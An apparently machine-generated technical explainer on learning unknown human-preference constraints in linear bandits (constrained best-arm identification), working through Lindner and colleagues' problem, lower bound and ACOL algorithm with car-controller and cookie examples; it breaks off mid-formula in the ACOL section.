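# Learning Unknown Human-Preference Constraints from Few, Costly Evaluations

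## A known goal and an unknown limit

In the machine learning problem of learning an unknown preference constraint, a decision-maker must pick one option from a list. The decision-maker can compute how well each option serves a stated goal, but can find out which options people accept only by asking them. Asking is slow and expensive, so the aim is to make the right choice after as few questions as possible. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem mathematically and gives an algorithm for solving it.

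Their formulation is a type of multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), does not know how well each one pays, and has to decide which to play next. Researchers call each option an arm. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error, and Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes bandits as a restricted form in which a choice yields information but does not change the environment.

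### Cookies and cars

The older of the two standard examples comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014). A food company wants a low-calorie version of a popular cookie. It can predict a recipe's calories with a simple calculation, but to find out whether the cookie still tastes good, it has to bake it and give it to people, who disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. The company therefore requires that at least 95% of test subjects like the cookie, and looks for the recipe with the fewest calories among those that pass.

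Measuring calories costs much less than testing taste, so the two should be evaluated separately. Gelbart and colleagues point out that earlier methods measured the goal and the constraint together. A company using one of them could pay for a full taste test and only then learn that the recipe had far too many calories to be of interest.

Lindner and colleagues add the example of a car manufacturer with a set of driving controllers, programs that steer a car and set its speed. All of them reach the destination, and the manufacturer wants the fastest one that also feels safe and comfortable. Travel time is easy to define and to compute from a simulated drive, but assessing perceived safety and comfort may require feedback from drivers and passengers. In their conference slides, Lindner and colleagues similarly split the instruction "Drive to the grocery store" into a goal (get there) and a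 constraint (follow the driving rules), which the instruction leaves unstated.

### The problem in symbols

Each option has a feature vector x, a list of d numbers. Its reward, θᵀx, is its score on the stated goal, computed by multiplying each feature by its weight in the list θ and adding the results. Its constraint value, φᵀx, is the same kind of sum with a different list of weights, φ. An option is feasible if its constraint value is at most a threshold τ.

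As an invented example, suppose the manufacturer has four controllers and records three features for each: minutes saved against a slow reference drive, hard brakings per trip, and close passes of other cars per trip. The goal is speed, so θ = (1, 0, 0). Suppose also that passengers' discomfort is weighted by φ = (0, 0.1, 0.2) and that their limit is τ = 1.

| Controller | Features x | Reward θᵀx | Constraint value φᵀx | Feasible? |
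|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 4, 5) | 6 | 1.4 | no |
| B | (4, 3, 2) | 4 | 0.7 | yes |
| C | (3, 5, 1) | 3 | 0.7 | yes |
| D | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |

The right choice is B, but the manufacturer can fill in only the first three columns by itself. To learn about the other two, it must request evaluations. Each evaluation shows people a single option and returns a noisy measurement of its constraint value.

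Lindner and colleagues call the resulting task constrained linear best-arm identification, or CBAI. An instance consists of a finite set of options X, the reward weights θ, the constraint weights φ and the threshold τ. The decision-maker knows X and θ but not φ or τ. In each step it selects an option x from X and observes φᵀx + η, where η is sub-Gaussian noise, meaning roughly that the errors average out to zero and that large ones are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. The goal is to identify, in as few steps as possible, an option

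x* ∈ argmax θᵀx, over all x in X with φᵀx ≤ τ.

The cookie example fits this form after two sign changes. The company wants few calories, so the reward is the negative of the calorie count, and the requirement that "at least 95% like it" becomes "at most 5% do not".

Linearity limits what the constraint can represent. In the table, the fifth close pass adds exactly as much discomfort as the first, and hard braking is no worse just after a near miss. A designer can soften this by adding features, such as the square of a count, but this adds weights to learn. A single φ also merges safety with comfort, so a very smooth ride could count as acceptable despite being slightly dangerous. Gelbart and colleagues allow any number of separate constraints, each with its own tolerance. Lindner and colleagues analyse only one, but expect their theory to extend to several linear constraints that must all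 hold.

### When nobody knows the threshold

Passengers don't think of their limit as a number, so τ is also unknown. This adds little to the mathematics, because φᵀx ≤ τ is the same as φᵀx − τ ≤ 0. We can therefore append a constant 1 to every feature vector and −τ to φ. Controller A becomes (6, 4, 5, 1), the weights become (0, 0.1, 0.2, −1), and the new constraint value of A is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. For B and C it is −0.3, and for D it is −1. The threshold is now zero for every problem, and the old threshold is one more weight to estimate. Lindner describes this as modelling the threshold as a constant shift in the constraint, and the driving features in the 2022 experiments end in a constant 1.

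The rewriting works only if each reading measures how far an option lies above or below people's limit. If passengers rated discomfort on a scale without indicating what level they found acceptable, τ would remain unknown no matter how many rides they took.

Yes-or-no verdicts do give that hint, and Lindner and colleagues fit them into the same model. They assume that all constraint values lie between −1 and 1, code the two answers as +1 and −1, and set the probability of +1 to (φᵀx + 1)/2. The average answer then equals φᵀx, and the model treats the variation of single answers around that average as noise. If +1 means "unacceptable", that is the verdict 70% of the time for controller A, 35% for B and C, and never for D.

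A threshold of zero therefore means that an option passes when no more than half of the verdicts go against it. The cookie company's 95% rule is far stricter and corresponds to a threshold of −0.9, which only controller D would meet. Passengers' verdicts can show how many of them object to a given ride, but the manufacturer has to make a policy decision about how many objectors to tolerate before the mathematics can start.

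The assumed range is also somewhat idealised. Lindner and colleagues scale the features until every constraint value fits between −1 and 1, which is easy for experimenters who wrote the true φ themselves but harder for a manufacturer who is trying to discover it. Gelbart and colleagues avoid this difficulty by passing an unbounded score through an S-shaped curve, which keeps the predicted share of satisfied tasters between 0 and 1. Exact formulas then no longer work, so they need approximation or sampling.

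### Bad options in the trial, a good one at the end

Lindner and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the learning phase, the decision-maker requests evaluations until it knows the constraint well enough to solve the problem. In the recommendation phase, it names one option. Infeasible options may appear in the learning phase, but the recommendation must be feasible.

This permission depends on where the trials take place. A controller that tailgates in a simulator hurts nobody, and showing it to people may be the quickest way to find out where their limit lies. A disappointing cookie costs one taste test. Gelbart and colleagues mention a case at the other extreme, a chemistry laboratory in which some mixtures of reagents explode, where nobody would want to find the boundary by experiment. (If the trials themselves must be safe, the problem changes and needs extra assumptions.)

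Because readings are noisy, feasibility can only be required with high probability. Lindner and colleagues fix an error probability δ in advance (0.05 in their experiments) and ask for a procedure that returns the best feasible option with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee needs no prior guess about φ, but it assumes that the constraint is linear and that the noise meets certain conditions. Gelbart and colleagues also require a probability of at least 1 − δ, but they mean the probability that a particular option satisfies the constraint according to a statistical model, which starts from prior assumptions and updates them with data. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the stated probability is badly wrong too.

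The CBAI guarantee treats all errors as equal, which is a reason for some caution in a safety setting. Recommending controller C, which is acceptable but a minute slower than B, is an error, and so is recommending A, which most passengers reject. A manufacturer would presumably mind the second error much more.

### Neighbouring problems

The goal of CBAI is to find the feasible option with the highest reward, which doesn't require knowing whether every other option is feasible. Testing until every option can be labelled feasible or infeasible would also work, but it would usually waste evaluations. Lindner and colleagues note that finding the best feasible option can take fewer samples than classifying all of them. Lindner makes the same distinction between active learning, which is used to learn an unknown function as a whole, and Bayesian optimisation, which is used only to find its highest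 point, though the two use similar tools. CBAI is closer to Bayesian optimisation, because an error in φ matters only if it changes the final choice.

Most bandit research instead aims to collect as much reward as possible while learning. It measures failure by regret, the sum over all trials of the difference between the expected reward of the best option and that of the option chosen. Regret suits a website that loses money each time it shows a poor advertisement, but it is a poor measure for simulated test drives, where a bad ride does no more harm than a good one. Lindner recommends the alternative, called pure exploration, when mistakes do little harm during learning but a lot after deployment.

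Much of the work on human feedback also uses people's judgments to estimate the reward, whereas in CBAI the reward is known from the start. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies the case where the reward is unknown. In its drug discovery example, a laboratory wants the most potent drug whose toxicity and solubility meet safety thresholds, and it has to measure all three properties. At each step, the laboratory chooses a drug and whether to test its potency or one of its constraints. The car manufacturer already knows the rewards, so it can use every evaluation to test the constraint and choose which options to evaluate based on their rewards.

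### Stopping when sure, or when the money runs out

"As few evaluations as possible" can mean two things. Under fixed confidence, the decision-maker sets δ and tries to use as few evaluations as it can to bring the probability of a wrong answer down to at most δ. Under fixed budget, it has a set number of evaluations, T, and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong answer. For a choice between two options, *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) compares fixed budget to a statistical test with a sample size chosen beforehand, and fixed confidence to a sequential test, in which the data determine when to stop.

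Lindner and colleagues define CBAI as a fixed-confidence problem. A manufacturer who has booked forty volunteers for one afternoon is closer to the fixed-budget case. For that case, Lindner and colleagues suggest stopping when the evaluations run out and recommending the best option that the data have already shown to be feasible. This option is not guaranteed to be optimal, and if the budget is very small, there may be nothing to recommend.

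Theorists long found the fixed-budget version harder to understand. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes it as apparently much harder unless the learner knows the problem's difficulty in advance, and *Open Problem* (2023) still lists its complexity for large samples as largely unknown. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, that a fixed budget requires no more samples than fixed confidence, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof shows how to convert any fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one, and it covers best-arm problems with structure, such as shared features. CBAI is closely related to these problems, but its readings concern a limit rather than the reward, so the theorem is a reason for optimism about budgeted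 CBAI but does not settle it.

### Why a few evaluations may be enough

In the example of the four controllers, with the threshold at zero, the manufacturer needs to establish only that B is feasible and A is not to be sure that B is the right choice. C and D are slower than B, so their constraint values cannot change the decision once B is known to be feasible. In general, the only options whose constraint values matter are the best feasible one and those with a reward at least as high.

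The number of controllers the manufacturer has to rule out depends on where people set the limit. Under the 95% rule, the right choice is D, the slowest controller, and the manufacturer has to rule out the other three.

Lindner and colleagues built an extreme test case in which two options lie almost on the boundary, one just inside it and one just outside, and both have a high reward. All the other options are comfortably feasible but have no reward. Adding more of these doesn't make the problem harder, because the learner still only needs to find out which side of the limit each of the two close options is on.

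Shared weights also reduce the number of evaluations needed. A manufacturer with four hundred controllers, all described by the same three features and the constant, has only four unknown numbers to estimate. Accurate readings on four suitably different controllers would be enough to predict the constraint value of every other one. For the same reason, it can be useful to evaluate an option that nobody would choose, if its features make it informative about one that somebody might.

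The manufacturer does not know at the outset that B is the answer, so it cannot know that C and D are irrelevant. It has to begin with all the options in the uncertain set, which contains those that the data have not yet shown to be feasible, infeasible, or worse than an option already known to be feasible. Once B has convincingly passed, the manufacturer can remove C and D from the set without having passengers ride in either.

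## How many evaluations the problem requires

Even with C and D settled, the manufacturer needs repeated evaluations of A and B because each evaluation is noisy. Choosing well which controller to show next reduces the number needed, but Lindner and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many evaluations any reliable procedure needs on average.

"Reliable" means that the procedure keeps the 1 − δ guarantee on every problem of this kind. Without that condition, the minimum number of evaluations would be zero, because a procedure that always answers "B" gets the manufacturer's problem right without asking anyone. A reliable procedure must collect enough evidence to distinguish the problem it faces from those with a different answer, and the proof derives how much evidence that takes. The proof assumes that the threshold is zero and that errors in the readings follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution)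 with variance 1.

### Telling two sets of weights apart

Let φ be the true constraint weights, and let φ′ be any weights under which a different option would be best. If the true weights were φ′ instead, the constraint value of option x would be higher by vᵀx, where v = φ′ − φ.

Suppose that people evaluate x and the reading is z = φᵀx + η. The usual measure of how strongly z favours φ over φ′ is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how probable z is under φ divided by how probable it is under φ′. For this kind of noise it equals

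½(z − φ′ᵀx)² − ½(z − φᵀx)² = ½(η − vᵀx)² − ½η² = ½(vᵀx)² − η · vᵀx.

The noise η has mean zero, so one reading contributes ½(vᵀx)² on average. If φ and φ′ agree about an option, evaluating it does not help distinguish them, no matter how many people evaluate it.

Let N be the total number of evaluations, which is random because the data determine when the procedure stops. Let λ(x) be the share of evaluations that go to option x, and let A_λ be the matrix Σ λ(x) x xᵀ, summed over all options. Since (vᵀx)² is the same as vᵀ(x xᵀ)v, the expected log-likelihood ratio for the whole procedure is

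½ · E[N] · vᵀA_λ v.

Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a probability distribution that the procedure follows. The argument also covers procedures that adapt to earlier results, if λ(x) is defined as the expected number of evaluations of x divided by the expected total, as in *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020).

A reliable procedure recommends the truly best option with probability at least 1 − δ if φ is true. If φ′ is true, that option is the wrong answer, and the procedure recommends it with probability at most δ. Only the readings can produce this difference in behaviour. An inequality in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* implies that the expected log-likelihood ratio must then be at least log(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.12 for δ = 0.05. (All logarithms here are natural.) Therefore

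E[N] ≥ 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) / (vᵀA_λ v).

This holds for every φ′ with a different answer, so the strictest requirement comes from the φ′ that minimizes vᵀA_λ v. Of these, it is the hardest to distinguish from φ with the chosen evaluations.

### Two ways for the answer to change

Changing the constraint from φ to φ′ = φ + v can change the best feasible option, x*, in two ways. It can make x* infeasible. The constraint value φᵀx* is at most zero, and φ′ᵀx* = φᵀx* + vᵀx* must be above zero, so this requires vᵀx* > −φᵀx*. The change can also make an option x with a higher reward feasible. Its constraint value φᵀx is positive, and φ′ᵀx must be at most zero, so this requires vᵀx ≤ −φᵀx.

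Nothing else changes the answer, since options with a lower reward do not matter while x* is feasible.

Both cases therefore lead to the same optimisation problem, which is to minimise vᵀA_λ v while moving the constraint value of one option by its distance from the limit, |φᵀx|. The value has to move up in the first case and down in the second, and slightly further than |φᵀx| in the first, though this does not affect the bound. The printed proof reverses the sign of v between the two cases, which does not affect the result because v enters it only through a square.

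Write c for the required shift, so that vᵀx = c and c² = (φᵀx)². The method of Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising something under an equation, gives A_λ v = γx for some number γ, and hence v = γA_λ⁻¹x. Substituting this into vᵀx = c gives γ = c/(xᵀA_λ⁻¹x). The minimum is then

vᵀA_λ v = γ · vᵀx = γc = (φᵀx)² / (xᵀA_λ⁻¹x).

The nearest rival is the φ′ that belongs to the smallest of these values, taken over x* and all options with a higher reward. Call these the relevant options. The bound becomes

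E[N] ≥ 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) · max over relevant x of [ xᵀA_λ⁻¹x / (φᵀx)² ].

The allocation λ is up to the procedure. Lindner and colleagues therefore define the complexity of a problem, written H here, as the value of this maximum under the best possible allocation:

H = min over λ of max over relevant x of [ xᵀA_λ⁻¹x / (φᵀx)² ].

Every reliable procedure needs at least 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) · H evaluations on average, or 4.24 · H for δ = 0.05.

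### What makes a problem expensive

The numerator, xᵀA_λ⁻¹x, measures uncertainty about an option. If the manufacturer spreads n evaluations according to λ and estimates φ by least squares, the estimate of φᵀx has variance xᵀA_λ⁻¹x / n. The ratio in the bound compares the squared standard error of this estimate with the squared distance from φᵀx to the limit. For δ = 0.05, the bound amounts to the familiar rule of evaluating until every relevant option lies about two standard errors from the limit (√4.24 ≈ 2.06).

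Because the distance is squared, halving it quadruples the number of evaluations required. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) gives an example from a related problem in which moving a constraint by 0.005 changes the best policy. The sample complexity rises to the order of 40,000, which is consistent with an inverse-square law, since 1/0.005² is 40,000.

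The bound is also proportional to the variance of the noise. The synthetic experiments of Lindner and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or a variance of 0.0025. Single yes-or-no verdicts on an option near the limit, coded as +1 and −1, have a variance close to 1, so a problem with such verdicts needs about 400 times as many evaluations as the same problem with the experimental noise.

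The maximum excludes options with a lower reward than x*, but the best allocation can still include them if their features are informative about a relevant option.

*Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* gives the corresponding bound for the ordinary best-arm problem, where the reward is unknown and there is no constraint. That bound involves pairs of options, because the learner has to find out which of two uncertain numbers is larger. This takes more evaluations than comparing one uncertain number with a fixed limit. The quantity that corresponds to H is 4/0.2² = 100 for two independent options whose rewards differ by 0.2, compared with 1/0.2² = 25 for one option at a distance of 0.2 from the limit.

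### A problem with three options

Suppose there are three options with the following rewards and constraint values, where the limit is zero.

| Option | Reward | Constraint value | Status | 1/distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1.0 | infeasible | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.2 | best feasible option | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.05 | feasible, lower reward | 400 |

The options are independent, meaning that each has its own feature and evaluating one gives no information about the others. The uncertainty term xᵀA_λ⁻¹x is then 1/λ(x), so an option that gets a tenth of the evaluations has ten times the variance of one that gets them all.

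Only options 1 and 2 are relevant, so option 3 gets no evaluations. The best allocation makes the larger of 1/λ(1) and 25/λ(2) as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal. Option 1 then gets 1/26 of the evaluations, option 2 gets 25/26, and both ratios equal 26. With δ = 0.05 and noise variance 1, the bound is 4.24 × 26, or about 110 evaluations. About 4 go to option 1, which is so far over the limit that a few evaluations are enough to show it, and about 106 go to option 2.

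When options are independent, H is the sum of 1/distance² over the relevant options. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* derives a similar sum for ordinary bandits by changing one option at a time and adding up the evaluations each change requires. Cai and Kandasamy also add up a term for each option, and when there are several constraints, they need only one violation to rule an option out.

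A manufacturer that wanted to know the status of every option would need many more evaluations. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) studies this task, using the example of mapping by sonar where a channel is at least 20 metres deep. Its lower bound contains the same ratio but takes the maximum over all options. In the three-option problem, the complexity rises to 1 + 25 + 400 = 426, and the bound rises to about 1,806 evaluations. Nearly all of the increase comes from option 3.

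Even for the smaller task, dividing the evaluations equally among the three options would give Option 2 only a third of them, raising the ratio from 26 to 75 and the minimum from 110 evaluations to about 318.

The figure of 110 is slightly too low because log(1/(2.4δ)) is a simplification of an exact expression, which *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* uses. At δ = 0.05 the exact value is 2.65 instead of 2.12, which raises the bound to about 138.

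The same quantities govern the fixed-budget case. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, study a version with an unknown reward and a set number of evaluations T. They prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation, calculated from the data by Bayes' rule, can shrink no faster than exp(−ΓT) in the long run, and they give an algorithm that achieves this rate. Four kinds of error determine Γ. Two appear in the proof above: mistaking an infeasible option with a higher reward for a feasible one, and mistaking the best option for an infeasible one. The other two concern options with a lower reward, which can look best only because the learner is unsure about the rewards. If the rewards are known, only the first two remain and Γ is 1/(2H). In the three-option problem Γ is 1/52, so every 36 additional evaluations roughly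 halve the probability of an error.

### Proving an answer and finding it

The best allocation depends on φ, which the manufacturer is trying to learn, so nobody can follow it from the start. Mason and colleagues make this point about their own bound. H is best understood as a measure of how many evaluations someone who already knows the answer would need to prove it to a sceptic. Lindner and colleagues show that such a person could evaluate options in the ideal proportions and finish after a number of evaluations of order H, up to logarithmic factors.

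Someone who doesn't already know the constraints may need more evaluations, and how many more depends on the problem. If the options are independent, the increase should be modest. The rewards are known, so the manufacturer can test options in descending order of reward and stop at the first one that passes, which never wastes an evaluation on an irrelevant option. If options share features, this order can be inefficient because the most informative option to evaluate may have a low reward.

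### The four controllers, with yes-or-no verdicts

The bound also applies to the manufacturer's problem. The feature vectors of its four controllers, with the constant included, are independent. A lies 0.4 above the limit and B 0.3 below it, so H is 1/0.4² + 1/0.3², or about 17.4. With noise of variance 1, the manufacturer needs at least 74 rides on average.

Under the 95% rule, all four controllers are relevant, and D, the only one that passes, is just 0.1 from the limit. H rises to about 106 and the bound to 450 rides, which suggests that a strict rule requires about six times as many rides as a simple majority.

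But this comparison depends on the bell-curve noise. The inequality in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* also holds for other kinds of noise if ½(vᵀx)² is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of one reading under the readings' true distribution. For yes-or-no verdicts, the bound is 72 rides instead of 74 under a majority rule, but it drops from 450 to about 53 under the 95% rule.

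The difference comes from D, to which no passenger ever objects. If the true rate of objection were 5%, a long run of rides without an objection would be unlikely, so such a run is strong evidence that the rate is lower. A model that gives every reading the same variance does not capture this. A manufacturer may therefore need slightly fewer verdicts to apply the strict rule than the majority rule, and the Gaussian formula is a good guide only when the limit is near an even split.

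### The worst case

H depends on φ, so the manufacturer cannot calculate it in advance. Lindner and colleagues therefore also give a cruder bound that holds for every problem:

H ≤ d/C²,

where d is the number of features and C is the smallest distance of any option from the limit.

The denominators in H are all at least C², so it remains to show that some allocation keeps xᵀA_λ⁻¹x at or below d for every option. Under any allocation, the λ-weighted average of this quantity is d, so its maximum cannot be lower than d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best allocation brings the maximum down to d. This allocation depends only on the features, so the manufacturer can compute it before the first ride.

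Some problems do require this many evaluations. In one example, d independent options all lie at distance C from the limit, and the only feasible one has the lowest reward. Every option is then relevant and adds 1/C² to H, so H equals d/C². Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations their algorithm ACOL needs matches this worst case up to logarithmic factors.

For most problems, the worst-case formula far overestimates the complexity. In the three-option problem, d is 3 and C is 0.05, the distance of the irrelevant option 3, so the formula gives 1,200, while the true complexity is 26.

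The number of options does not appear in d/C². For the manufacturer with four hundred controllers, d is 4, and if no controller is closer than 0.1 to the limit, H is at most 400 and the lower bound is at most about 1,700 rides. Both figures would also hold for forty thousand controllers that met this condition. In practice, a longer list will probably include some controllers closer to the limit, so C will shrink as the list grows. This raises the number of rides actually needed only if the added controllers near the limit are relevant.

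### An option exactly on the limit

If a relevant option's constraint value is exactly zero, the denominator of its ratio is zero and H is infinite, so no reliable procedure has a finite expected number of evaluations. An arbitrarily small change in φ would make the option infeasible, and no number of noisy readings can rule out every such change. This can only happen to the best option, because an option at exactly zero counts as feasible, and if it had a higher reward than x* it would be the best option. In the three-option problem, moving option 2 from −0.2 to 0 would leave the manufacturer testing it forever. Moving option 3 to 0 would not affect the choice, but it would make classifying all three options impossible.

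An exact tie is unlikely, but near misses also require many evaluations, for the same reason. When the options are independent, a single relevant option at a distance of 0.01 adds 10,000 to H, which corresponds to more than 42,000 evaluations. For a preference constraint, this would be a poor use of evaluations, since they would only settle whether slightly more or slightly less than half of all passengers object.

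The usual remedy is to accept an answer that is nearly right. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, let the recommended option exceed the limit by a set tolerance and fall short of the best safe reward by the same amount. Their bound on the number of samples adds this tolerance to the distance in the denominator, so the denominator can never reach zero. Mason and colleagues introduce a tolerance for the same purpose. On the scale of yes-or-no verdicts, a tolerance of 0.1 means accepting a controller that up to 55% of passengers object to when the limit is 50%.

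A manufacturer that refuses to exceed the limit at all can apply the whole tolerance to the reward. It would still require a feasible controller, but one only at least as fast as the fastest controller that clears the limit by a set margin. If option 2 sat exactly on the limit and the margin were 0.05, option 3 would be acceptable, though its reward is one unit lower than option 2's.

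## Choosing which option to show people next

The ideal allocation depends on φ, which is unknown, so the manufacturer has to choose the next ride using the features, the rewards and the verdicts so far. The methods that Lindner and colleagues compare all estimate φ by least squares and use the same test to decide when to stop. They differ in which options they evaluate, and this choice also affects how large a margin of error the estimates need.

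### An estimate and its margin of error

Suppose passengers have evaluated options x₁, …, xₙ and given readings y₁, …, yₙ. Least squares finds the weights φ̂ whose predictions φ̂ᵀxᵢ minimize the sum of squared differences from the readings. The solution is φ̂ = A⁻¹b, where A = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and b = Σ yᵢxᵢ. If each option has its own feature, φ̂ᵀx is the average reading for x. If options share features, a ride with one controller also changes the estimates for others.

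Since yᵢ = φᵀxᵢ + ηᵢ, the error for option x is a weighted sum of the noise terms:

φ̂ᵀx − φᵀx = Σ wᵢηᵢ, where wᵢ = xᵀA⁻¹xᵢ.

If the manufacturer chooses every ride in advance, the weights wᵢ are fixed numbers. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance 1, the error then follows a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation s(x) = √(xᵀA⁻¹x), called the standard error.

An error larger than z standard errors in either direction has a probability of at most exp(−z²/2). The manufacturer needs all its intervals to hold at once, so it can allow each of the |X| options a failure probability of δ/|X|. Solving for z gives the interval

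φ̂ᵀx ± √(2 log(|X|/δ)) · s(x).

Lindner and colleagues use this interval for plans fixed in advance. Their printed statement has an extra square root, but the proof uses the correct form. With δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 2.9 for three options and 4.2 for four hundred, so the much longer list widens the intervals by only about 45%.

The manufacturer can also use the intervals to decide when to stop. With high probability, an option is feasible if its whole interval lies at or below zero and infeasible if its whole interval lies above zero. The manufacturer can stop once these results and the known rewards leave no options in the uncertain set.

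### Why reacting to the answers widens the intervals

This derivation fails if the manufacturer uses earlier verdicts to decide what to show next, because the weights wᵢ then depend on the noise and the error may not follow a bell curve.

*Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem by simulating two options that both have a true value of 0.3. A common selection rule usually picks the option with the higher average so far and occasionally picks one at random. In 5,000 runs of 1,000 readings each, the errors of the least-squares estimate were far from a bell curve, so the usual confidence intervals were not valid. An option whose early readings are low by chance gets few further readings, so its average stays low, while one whose early readings are high by chance gets many more, which correct its average. *Fully adaptive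 algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (2017) also notes that adaptive choice biases the least-squares estimate.

A different interval, from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), remains valid under any adaptive rule. In the form given by Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, its half-width is

[ σ√(d log((1 + nL²/κ)/δ)) + √κ · S ] · s(x).

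Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, L is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and S is an upper limit on the length of φ. Adding the constant κ to the diagonal of A ensures that an estimate exists from the first reading.

The important difference is the factor √d. Under a fixed plan, the squared error for one option, measured in standard errors, averages 1. The squared error of the whole vector φ̂, measured the same way, is the sum of d such terms, so it averages d. An adaptive rule could happen to favour the direction in which the noise has distorted φ̂ most, so the interval for every option has to allow for the total error. Because the number of evaluations grows with the square of the width, a factor of √d in the width means roughly d times as many evaluations.

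In the worst case, no estimation method can avoid this. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) discusses a lower bound proved by Khamaru and colleagues. If the data collection can be arbitrarily adaptive, the scaled squared error for even a single weight can be of order d·log n, while for a fixed plan it is 1. The 2023 paper also shows that if only k of the d features depend on earlier answers and the rest are random, the factor is about k instead of d. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar result for kernel models, which fit flexible curves instead of linear functions. For some of these models, the known wide interval is the best possible, apart from a constant factor.

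But these results concern adversarial selection rules, and a sensible rule may be much less harmful. If the options are independent, for example, each average depends only on that option's own readings. An interval that holds for every possible number of readings is then enough, and it introduces an extra logarithmic term instead of a factor of √d.

### Plans made in advance

The simplest plan is uniform choice, which gives every option the same number of evaluations. It can use the narrow interval, and it finds the right answer with the required probability if it continues long enough. However, its efficiency depends on the mix of options in the list. Suppose 99 of 100 controllers have the features (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Under uniform choice, the single (0, 1) controller gets 1% of the rides, so after n rides its estimate has variance 100/n. Splitting the rides evenly between the two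 kinds would reduce this to 2/n.

G-allocation avoids this waste by choosing the λ that minimises the largest value of xᵀA_λ⁻¹x over all options. The name comes from "G-optimal design" in the statistics of experiments. The worst-case bound d/C² comes from this allocation, and Lindner and colleagues prove that a procedure based on it needs on the order of d/C² evaluations. Soare and colleagues find the same for the ordinary best-arm problem, where G-allocation is optimal in the worst case even though it doesn't use the readings to choose which option to evaluate next.

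G-allocation does not use the rewards either, so it estimates the slowest controller's constraint value as precisely as the fastest's, even after the slowest can no longer be the best choice.

### Choosing by reward

The manufacturer could instead always evaluate the uncertain option with the highest reward, a rule that Lindner and colleagues call MaxRew-U. In the three-option problem, the constraint values are +1, −0.2 and −0.05, listed from the highest-reward option to the lowest. With the wide interval, MaxRew-U needs about 1,110 evaluations, with only 30 on option 1 and none on option 3. The calculation sets σ, L and κ to 1 and S to 1.1, slightly more than the true length of φ, and assumes that the estimates equal the true values.

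The rule does worse when options share features. Suppose a hundred controllers each have two features, a constant 1 and a value that ranges from −1 to 1 across the controllers. Dividing n rides evenly between the two extreme controllers gives every controller's estimate a variance of at most 2/n. MaxRew-U would instead use every ride on the fastest controller until it was clear whether that controller met the comfort constraint. Those rides give almost no information about how discomfort changes with the second feature, so the manufacturer would know little about the next controller on the list.

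A second rule, MaxRew-F, comes from methods for problems in which the trials themselves must be safe. It first chooses options at random to find a feasible one, then evaluates only options already shown to be feasible, picking the one with the highest reward. In the three-option problem, suppose the random phase shows that option 2 is feasible before it has determined whether option 1 is. The rule would then evaluate option 2 forever, because those readings contain no information about option 1. Lindner and colleagues report that the rule got stuck in all their test problems except one designed to suit it.

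### ACOL, line by line

Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL) focuses on the uncertain set without widening the confidence interval by a factor of √d. It works in rounds and changes its plan only between them. Because the plan is fixed within each round, the narrow interval applies. Soare and colleagues had used the same technique for the ordinary best-arm problem.

At the start, every option is in the uncertain set and the set of known feasible options is empty. Round t then has these steps:

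1. Set the error allowance for the round to δₜ = δ²/t².
2. Find the allocation λ that minimises the largest value of xᵀA_λ⁻¹x over the uncertain options. Call this minimum ρₜ.
3. Set the number of evaluations to Nₜ = 2²ᵗ⁺³ · log(|X|/δₜ) · (1 + ε) · ρₜ, rounded up, or to a minimum length r(ε) if that is larger.
4. Turn λ into a list of Nₜ evaluations and carry them out.
5. Estimate φ from this round's readings and compute the interval for every option.
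6. Add the options whose intervals lie at or below zero to the feasible set. Remove from the uncertain set these options, those whose intervals lie above zero, and those with a lower reward than the best option in the feasible set.
7. If the uncertain set is empty, recommend the best option in the feasible set. Otherwise, begin round t + 1.

Step 2 is G-allocation, except that the maximum is taken over only the uncertain options. The evaluations can still go to any option. Suppose that, of the hundred controllers above, only those with a feature between −0.1 and 0.1 are still uncertain. Dividing n rides between the two controllers at ±0.1 gives a largest variance of 2/n, but dividing them between the extremes at ±1 gives 1.01/n, so riding in controllers that the manufacturer has already ruled out is about twice as efficient.

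The formula in step 3 makes the intervals shrink on schedule. By the end of the round, the interval of an uncertain option has a width of at most

2 · √(2 log(|X|/δₜ) · (1 + ε) · ρₜ / Nₜ),

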